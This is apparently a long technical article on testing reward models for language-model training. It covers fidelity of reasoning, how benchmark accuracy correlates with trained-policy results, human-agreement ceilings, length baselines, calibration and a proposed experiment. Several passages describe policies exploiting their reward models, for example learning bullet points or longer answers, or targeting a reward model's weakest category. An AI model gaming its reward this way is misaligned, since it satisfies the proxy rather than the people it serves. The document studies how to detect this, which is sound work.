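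The difference is in the reasons the two models give. In the paper's example, a user says a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, and the other is clinical. A reward model that prefers the sympathetic answer because of its bullet points picks the right answer, but a policy trained on such choices will learn to write bullet points.

To measure this, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair. For HelpSteer3 it combined the reviews of human annotators. For the PPE votes and RewardBench 2, which have no written reasons, it saw the correct label and explained it. Gemini then identified the deciding factors in the reference explanation and checked whether the reward model's explanation included them. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons pass:

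fidelity = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons)

On the PPE votes, RRM-32B's reasoning was wrong in 62.4% of its correct verdicts. Its fidelity, the share of all verdicts that were correct for the right reasons, is therefore 0.651 × 0.376, or 24.5%. Qwen3-14B's reasoning was wrong in 36.9% of its correct verdicts, which gives a fidelity of 41.1%.

The first two rows of the table show how well accuracy and fidelity correlate with the trained policies' average results. The last two repeat the calculation without RRM-32B, using the published scores of the other six reward models.

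| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.366 | 0.382 | 0.220 |
| Fidelity | 0.947 | 0.924 | 0.963 |
| Accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Fidelity predicts better either way, but most of accuracy's apparent failure comes from one reward model. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence of how accuracy predicts results for more ordinary reward models. The failure still matters, because developers want to detect a reward model that looks fine but ruins the policy.

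Fidelity also might not work as well elsewhere. Gemini wrote the reference explanations and did the checking, so a high score may partly reflect how similar a reward model's reasoning is to Gemini's. Lai and colleagues had trained two of the seven reward models to give reasons that match such references. They acknowledge that a pair can have several valid explanations, but argue that this matters little in practice because the strongest models rarely fail the check. The method also can't be applied to the many reward models that return only a number.

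The team measured the outcome as an average of eight tests, five with checkable answers and three in which judge models score chat answers. No people rated the policies. The best policy gained an average of 22 points on the three chat tests and lost 0.8 points on the other five. Fidelity therefore predicted mostly the scores that judge models gave.

### A user's own criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* also tested whether accuracy on its benchmark predicts better policies. The test used six reward models and a very small policy with half a billion parameters, and a judge model scored the policy's answers against what each user had asked for. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the judge's scores was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. The correlations were lower for two older sets of personalised pairs, between 0.03 and 0.14.

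This is very weak evidence for the benchmark, though the paper presents it as strong. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The least accurate of the six, InternLM2-1.8B, averaged about 54% on the benchmark but came second in both best-of-16 and PPO.

The PPO runs were also unusual because they omitted the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point. Two of the six policies scored lower on average than the untrained model, and another scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but only 0.02 on questions about society. Without the penalty, the results may depend more on how easily a policy can exploit a reward model than on how often the reward model is right.

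The judge agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. But those pairs are easy to tell apart by the user's criteria, on which people rated the chosen answers about 4.9 out of 5 on average and the rejected answers about 1.5. The judge may be less reliable on a policy's ordinary answers, where the differences are smaller.

### Simulated walkers

An older study from outside language modelling, *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), compared human and synthetic labels directly. The researchers trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. Fifty people watched each pair of short clips and chose the better attempt, and the majority's choice became the human label. The synthetic label came from the simulator's formula for scoring each task, not from a judge model.

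In the first round, both kinds of label covered the same clips, so the comparison is clean. Policy performance here is a fraction of what the figure achieves when it trains on the simulator's formula directly:

| Task | Labels that match | Performance, human labels | Performance, synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

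The labels matched least often for running, but the two running policies performed most alike. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that two sets of labels can differ often and still produce similar policies. Some of the disagreement is probably harmless, because people sometimes declared a tie and the formula never produced one.

Over the full ten rounds, policies trained on human and synthetic labels performed almost identically until the last round of labels. After that, the ones trained on synthetic labels did better, especially at standing (0.96 against 0.61). The team thinks people were less able to guide the figure once its attempts were close to what they wanted. But the final policies were also graded with the simulator's formula, which had produced the synthetic labels, and this gave those labels an advantage.

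The common practice of discarding pairs that raters disagree about can hurt performance. When the team trained on the 100 pairs with the most agreement instead of 100 random pairs, performance fell from 0.66 to 0.55 for standing and from 0.87 to 0.56 for walking, but changed little for running. Pairs with less agreement evidently contain information that a reward model needs, at least in this setting.

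### The outcome affects which test looks useful

These studies disagree partly because they graded the policies differently:

| Study | Use of the reward model | What graded the result | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 (PPE votes) |
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | Mostly correct answers | 0.87 (RewardBench 2) |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | Mostly correct answers | Plateau above a basic level |
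| Lai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Correct answers and judge models | 0.22 to 0.38 (three benchmarks) |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Best-of-16 and PPO | A judge model with the user's criteria | 0.26 and 0.37 (its own pairs) |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | The simulator's formula | None apparent |

A reward model that has learned voters' preference for longer answers should train a policy that voters like, but that preference won't help the policy solve maths problems. The Arena experiment shows a small effect of this kind. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the policies' Arena scores for style, the reward models' accuracy on human votes predicted the scores slightly less well, while their accuracy on checkable answers predicted them as well as before.

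In the two studies that used the PPE votes, accuracy on them had a correlation of 0.77 with Arena scores but only 0.22 with the mixture of tests in *R-Align*. The studies measured different outcomes, and the reward models in *R-Align* also all matched between 62% and 66% of the votes, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes training Tülu policies with 17 reward models and compares how well two benchmarks predicted the policies' performance. The reward models' accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in performance, while their accuracy on a benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%.

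Despite its small size, the Arena experiment is therefore the most relevant for a developer who wants a chatbot that people prefer. Its results support choosing reward models by their agreement with human votes rather than by RewardBench. The experiment is much less useful to a developer who wants correct answers, and a test with checkable answers would suit that goal better.

### When one scorer supplies both the labels and the grades

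In two studies from 2026, the same scorer labeled the test pairs and graded the policies, yet accuracy still predicted results poorly. This suggests that mismatched outcomes are not the whole problem.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain how this can happen. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, the push that an answer receives from training is:

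push = probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and the policy writes it 1% of the time. A mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and appears 20% of the time, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.62. Training pushes each answer up by its probability times the gap between its reward and the average, so the best answer gets a push of 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, and the mediocre one gets 0.20 × 1.42, or about 0.28. The mediocre answer's probability grows much faster, and the policy can get stuck on it. The team proves that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

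Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well. The best answer's push rises slightly, to about 0.020, and the mediocre answer's push falls just below zero, so the policy moves directly toward the best answer. On a pairwise test, this reward model would fail every pair that compares the mediocre answer with a bad one. The mistake therefore lowers the reward model's accuracy but speeds up training. Other mistakes, such as those on answers the policy almost never writes, hardly affect training.

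The team then trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. They used ArmoRM in place of human preferences, both to label the pairs and to grade the policies. They also tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a mistake if the wrongly preferred answer scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted better than ordinary accuracy, but no version reached a correlation of 0.4, and some correlations were negative. Results were similar when a GPT model compared the policies' answers.

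Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar problem in creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter evaluator on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label more stories and trained two kinds of smaller judges on those labels, one that reasons before giving a verdict and one that answers immediately.

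At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the evaluator more often than the judges that answer immediately. But when the judges were used to train policies, with fresh answers at each step, the immediate judges' policies reached higher peak ratings from the evaluator in seven of eight comparisons. With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the peak was 961 for the immediate judge's policy and 803 for the reasoning judge's. Training on the evaluator's labels had raised that reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, yet its policy later fell to 501, below the 542 reached with the same judge before that training. Some reasoning judges from partway through training also produced better policies than the finished, more accurate version.

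The evaluator was trained on human-written stories, so its ratings of the policies' later stories may be unreliable. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be to blame.

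## How to test a reward model for agreement with people

Testing reward models on human votes is much cheaper than training a policy with every candidate, but the score means little unless the developer chooses the pairs, voters and comparisons carefully. About 1,000 votes are enough for a useful first test.

### Collect new votes on the policy's own answers

The test answers should come from the policy that the reward model will train. The developer collects prompts from the intended users, samples several answers to each with some randomness, and asks people to choose between two of them. During training, the reward model has to rank answers from a single policy, so a test on answers from many chatbots partly measures a skill it won't need. The test should also exclude answers with deliberately inserted errors, because these differ from the mistakes the policy makes on its own.

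Pairs of outputs from the same policy are harder to judge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on training language models with human comparisons, warns that such pairs often have no clear right answer when the two outputs are similar. The reward model will score lower on them than on pairs from different chatbots, but its score will measure how well it handles the comparisons that matter in training.

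New votes also reduce the risk that the test has leaked into training data. Frick and colleagues point out that they can repeat their data collection on Arena at any time, which would also add newer chatbots and reflect any change in people's tastes. Even a private test set becomes less reliable if the developer keeps using it to choose between reward models, so the final score needs to come from a second set.

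The voters should resemble the people who will use the chatbot, and should not have labelled the training data. The 2019 paper calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the raters who trained it. A good result would show that the model had learned to please those raters, perhaps by exploiting quirks of the labelling process.

### Ask several people about some of the pairs

One vote per pair is enough to measure accuracy but not the agreement ceiling. To estimate the ceiling, the developer can pick 200 of the pairs at random and have four people judge each one. If two raters agree 63% of the time on average, the formula gives a ceiling of 75.5%. With only 200 pairs, sampling error means the true ceiling could be anywhere from about 72% to 79%.

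Many studies use three raters. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), for example, had three experts annotate each of 100 samples. But three raters can't test the formula's assumption that all pairs are equally hard. Two raters would also agree 63% of the time if everyone agreed on 26% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, and the ceiling would then be only 63%. In either case, three raters would be unanimous on about 45% of pairs. A fourth rater can usually show which case is closer to the truth, because four raters would split evenly on about 41 of the 200 pairs if all were equally hard, and on about 56 if raters chose at random on most of them.

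### Better labels or easier pairs

Developers can also try to make the labels more reliable. Baig, Joren and Benton did this for *TASTE*, a 2026 benchmark of AI safety research proposals, unrelated to the graphic-design study of the same name mentioned earlier. A language model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

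The table shows how often they agreed, in percent, by how confident the first researcher was:

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56 | 46 |
| Medium | 49 | 42 |
| Strong | 59 | 68 |
| All | 53 | 49 |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped only where researchers were confident. The 68% figure comes from 65 comparisons, so its sampling error is about six points.

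The team then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. Among pairs of proposals for the same prompt, this raised agreement from 68% to 83% but cut the number of pairs from 58 to 18. To get a larger benchmark, they added pairs of proposals written for different prompts and limited how often any proposal could appear. The final 92 pairs have an estimated human agreement of 77%, but that estimate often combines scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

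These filters probably make a test easier for people. The published figures imply that researchers agreed only about 62% of the time on the same-prompt comparisons that the two-point rule removed. A reward model has to judge many such close calls when it scores a policy's answers, so its accuracy on the filtered pairs could overstate how well it will do in use. Pairs that are clear to people can still be hard for models. The best model the team tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal only 60% of the time, and most others were close to chance.

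The recorded discussions suggest that only some disagreements are worth removing. Misreadings, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work caused 32% of them. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work, or from different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. Discussion can correct a misreading, but dropping every disputed pair also removes those on which people want different things.

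A developer can score a reward model on both initial votes and confident, revised votes by keeping every pair and recording each rater's confidence and votes before and after discussion. If the aim is to predict what users will pick, the main score should use the votes from before discussion, because users don't discuss answers with a colleague first. The score on confident, revised votes can be reported beside it.

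### Compare the score with simple baselines

The longest-answer baseline needs to be run on the same votes as the reward model, because its accuracy varies from one set of votes to another. In Frick and colleagues' data, it matches 56.6% of votes on Chinese prompts and 67.4% on a small set of Spanish ones. ArmoRM is slightly more accurate than the baseline overall, but about equally accurate on Chinese prompts.

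A prompt-free baseline shows how much of the score comes from the answers alone. The simplest version runs the reward model on the two answers with an empty prompt, but empty prompts are rare in training data, so the result may be misleadingly low. A small model trained only on answers is a better baseline. If it matches 62% of votes and the full reward model matches 64%, the prompt may be adding very little. People prefer some answers whatever the question was, so a prompt-free score above 50% isn't in itself a fault.

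RMGAP, where the right answer depends on the prompt, includes this check. Zhou and Li also wrote two paraphrases of every prompt and counted how often a reward model ranked the four answers in the same order for all three wordings. Developers can run this test on their own prompts without collecting more votes.

### Break the score down

Comparing a reward model's accuracy on votes for the shorter answer with its accuracy on votes for the longer one shows whether it relies on length. If people choose the longer answer 60% of the time, 1,000 votes include about 400 for the shorter answer, and accuracy on those has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

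If the test includes answers by other models, pairs in which one model wrote both answers should have a separate score. Similar answers from different chatbots are not a good substitute. All 13 reward models score within about two points of their overall accuracy on PPE's category for similar responses.

Close calls are the pairs on which the four raters split evenly or nearly so. When people split evenly, even a perfect predictor matches only half of the votes, so accuracy is of no use there. The gap between a reward model's scores for the two answers is more informative. It should be small when people are divided and large when they agree. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) plots this gap against annotators' confidence and finds that the two are correlated.

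A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each answer. Across all pairs where the Bradley–Terry formula gives an answer an 80% chance of winning, about 80% of voters should choose that answer. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models' calibration correlates strongly but not perfectly with their benchmark accuracy, so both are worth reporting. The paper also shows how averages can hide errors. Suppose a forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain in two equally common kinds of weather, and it rains 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other. The forecasts are right on average but wrong for each kind of weather. A reward model's errors on coding and creative writing can cancel out in the same way, so developers should check calibration within each kind of prompt.

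The report should give the worst category as well as the average, because a policy may learn to exploit its reward model's weakest area. Before comparing categories, Frick and colleagues subtracted the average score of all reward models in each category and divided by the spread. Otherwise, a reward model's worst category would usually be the one that is hardest for all of them.

A low score in a small category may be due to chance. If a reward model had a true accuracy of 64% in each of six categories, with about 170 votes per category, its lowest score would still be around 59% on average. The developer should collect new votes in the weakest category before concluding that the reward model has a problem there.

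### Test correctness separately

A single average hides any conflict between predicting people's preferences and picking correct answers. Always choosing the longest answer beats guessing on the PPE votes, but on pairs of programs from one coding test it picks the working one only 31% of the time. A reward model that learned to score longer answers higher could therefore improve on votes and get worse on code with no change in its combined score.

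Correctness tests can use far more answers than people could read. Frick and colleagues had reward models choose from growing sets of up to 32 answers and recorded how often the choice was right. On the coding test, many reward models started to choose wrong answers more often as the sets grew, which pairwise accuracy would not have revealed. This happened because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model overrates.

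The preference test can also leave out questions with a right answer. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) removed such prompts from its data because people choose between answers to them mostly based on correctness. After the removal, 27,734 pairs remained.

### A worked report

Suppose 1,000 people each vote on a different pair, and the reward model matches 640 of the votes. The 95% margin of error is:

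1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000) = 0.030

The accuracy is therefore 64%, give or take three points. If some people vote many times or many pairs share a prompt, the votes are not independent and the true margin is wider.

The longest-answer baseline matches 60% of the same votes. The next step is to calculate how much of the distance from guessing to the ceiling each one covers:

share of the distance = (accuracy − 50) / (ceiling − 50)

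The two ceilings in the table correspond to agreement rates of 63% and 73%:

| | Ceiling 75.5% | Ceiling 84% |
|---|---|---|
| Longest-answer baseline, 60% | 39% | 29% |
| Reward model, 64% | 55% | 41% |
| Reward model, low end (61%) | 43% | 32% |
| Reward model, high end (67%) | 67% | 50% |

The developer can say that the reward model predicts these voters' choices better than guessing. The developer can also say that it achieves roughly 40 to 55% of the possible improvement over guessing, provided the report states the ceilings and the sampling error. A rule that only counts words could achieve most of that improvement.

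How sure we can be that the reward model beats the length rule depends on how often they pick different answers. If they differ on 300 pairs, and the reward model is right on 170 of those and the rule on 130, the four-point lead has a margin of error of 3.4 points and is probably real. If they differ on 500 pairs, and the reward model is right on 270 and the rule on 230, the lead is still four points, but the margin grows to 4.4, so the lead could be chance. The report should therefore include the number of pairs on which they differ.

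The same calculation applies when comparing two reward models. If they differ on 30% of pairs, the developer needs about 2,900 votes before a two-point lead exceeds its margin of error. With 1,000 votes, a reward model that matches 64% of them may be no better than one that matches 62%.

Some of the 36% of votes that the reward model disagreed with went against the majority view, so the result doesn't mean that the model is wrong about 36% of answers. The result also doesn't show how well the model would do with other voters or another policy. The same model could score 93% on RewardBench without contradicting this result, since the two tests use different pairs and have different ceilings.

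### An experiment to separate the four explanations

A test like this measures the gap, but to explain it, a researcher would have to vary the pairs and the labels independently.

The experiment uses one set of prompts and two kinds of answer pairs. Natural pairs contain two ordinary answers from the same policy, and constructed pairs contain one ordinary answer and one with a deliberate error. People and a judge model each label every pair, with no information about how it was made. The researcher trains a copy of the same base model on each of the four combinations of pair type and label source, using equal numbers of pairs. The researcher then tests all four reward models on held-out pairs from every combination, which gives 16 scores.

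Each explanation predicts a different pattern on the four test sets. For tuning, the table describes how far existing leaderboard models are ahead of the newly trained ones:

| Explanation | Constructed pairs, judge labels | Constructed pairs, human labels | Natural pairs, judge labels | Natural pairs, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs | High | High | Low | Low |
| Model taste | High | High, or slightly lower after training on judge labels | High after training on judge labels | Low after training on judge labels, higher after human ones |
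| Noisy votes | High | Fairly high, since most people spot the error | High | Low after any training |
| Tuning | Large lead | Large lead | Little or no lead | Little or no lead |

Natural pairs with judge labels are the most useful test set. If easy pairs cause the gap, scores should already drop on this set. If the judge's preferences or noise in human votes cause it, a reward model trained on the judge's labels should do well on this set and fail only on the human labels.

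Comparing reward models trained on different labels then separates taste from noise. Suppose that, on natural pairs, a model trained on judge labels scores 80% against judge labels and 62% against human ones, a drop of 18 points. A model trained on human labels scores 70% and 66%, a drop of four. Noise in the human votes lowers both models' scores against human labels. Taste increases the first model's drop, because that model learned the judge's taste, and reduces the second's, because that model learned people's. If these two effects are equal, noise accounts for 11 points (the average of the drops) and taste for seven points in either direction. This split is only rough, because noisy labels also make training worse.

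Leaderboard models might lead on constructed pairs because they are tuned to RewardBench, or simply because they are good at spotting errors. To tell which, the researcher could build half of the constructed test pairs with RewardBench's methods and half with new ones. Models tuned to RewardBench should lead mainly on the first half.

The experiment is affordable. It would take one human vote on each of 10,000 natural and 10,000 constructed training pairs, and four on each of 2,000 test pairs, for a total of 28,000 votes. At $1.30 a vote, the price per pair that Banerjee and colleagues used in their cost comparison, that comes to $36,400.

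### Studies that have run part of it

Several studies cover the natural pairs. Among them, Lee and colleagues compare human labels with AI labels, and Driss and colleagues compare Arena votes with Gemini's labels. *Curriculum-RLAIF* checks a judge's labels, then a reward model trained with AI feedback, against human labels.

In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, a small judge trained on human preferences predicted held-out human labels better than the majority vote of eight untrained judges. A single judge also beat a majority vote in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, where the best judge alone matched 75.3% of the experts' verdicts and the majority vote of three judges matched 69.2%. Adding more judges is therefore a poor replacement for human labels in the experiment.

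The way the researcher questions the judge could change the results too. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) used 1,000 pairs from each of three human-labelled datasets and asked Llama 3.1 405B either to compare the two answers or to score each one separately:

| Dataset | Match with human labels, comparing | Match with human labels, scoring separately |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 72.8% | 79.3% |
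| Helpfulness | 68.1% | 74.3% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 81.6% |

A 21-point difference on harmlessness is larger than many of the effects the experiment is meant to detect, so the experiment should include both formats.

*DSArena* (2026), which ranks language models as data science agents, had three judge models vote on 500 pairs that people had already judged. It measures which features of the answers each group favours and fits a separate ranking to each judge's votes. This design can show where preferences differ, but with one human vote per pair it can't show how much of the disagreement is noise.

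In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, three judges each agreed with people about 70% of the time and with one another about 80% of the time. If human votes were free of noise and the judges made independent mistakes, the judges would agree with one another only 58% of the time. The higher agreement looks like evidence that the models share a taste that people don't.

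But noisy votes could produce the same figures. If the ceiling is 75.5%, a judge that matches 70% of single votes matches the majority view on 89% of pairs. Two such judges with independent mistakes would agree on 81% of pairs, even without a shared taste. If the ceiling is 84%, they would match the majority view on 79% of pairs and agree on only 67%, so something else would have to explain the other 13 points. Position bias could explain some of them, since all three judges favoured the second answer and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it over 60% of the time. Only repeated human votes on the same pairs would show which ceiling is right.
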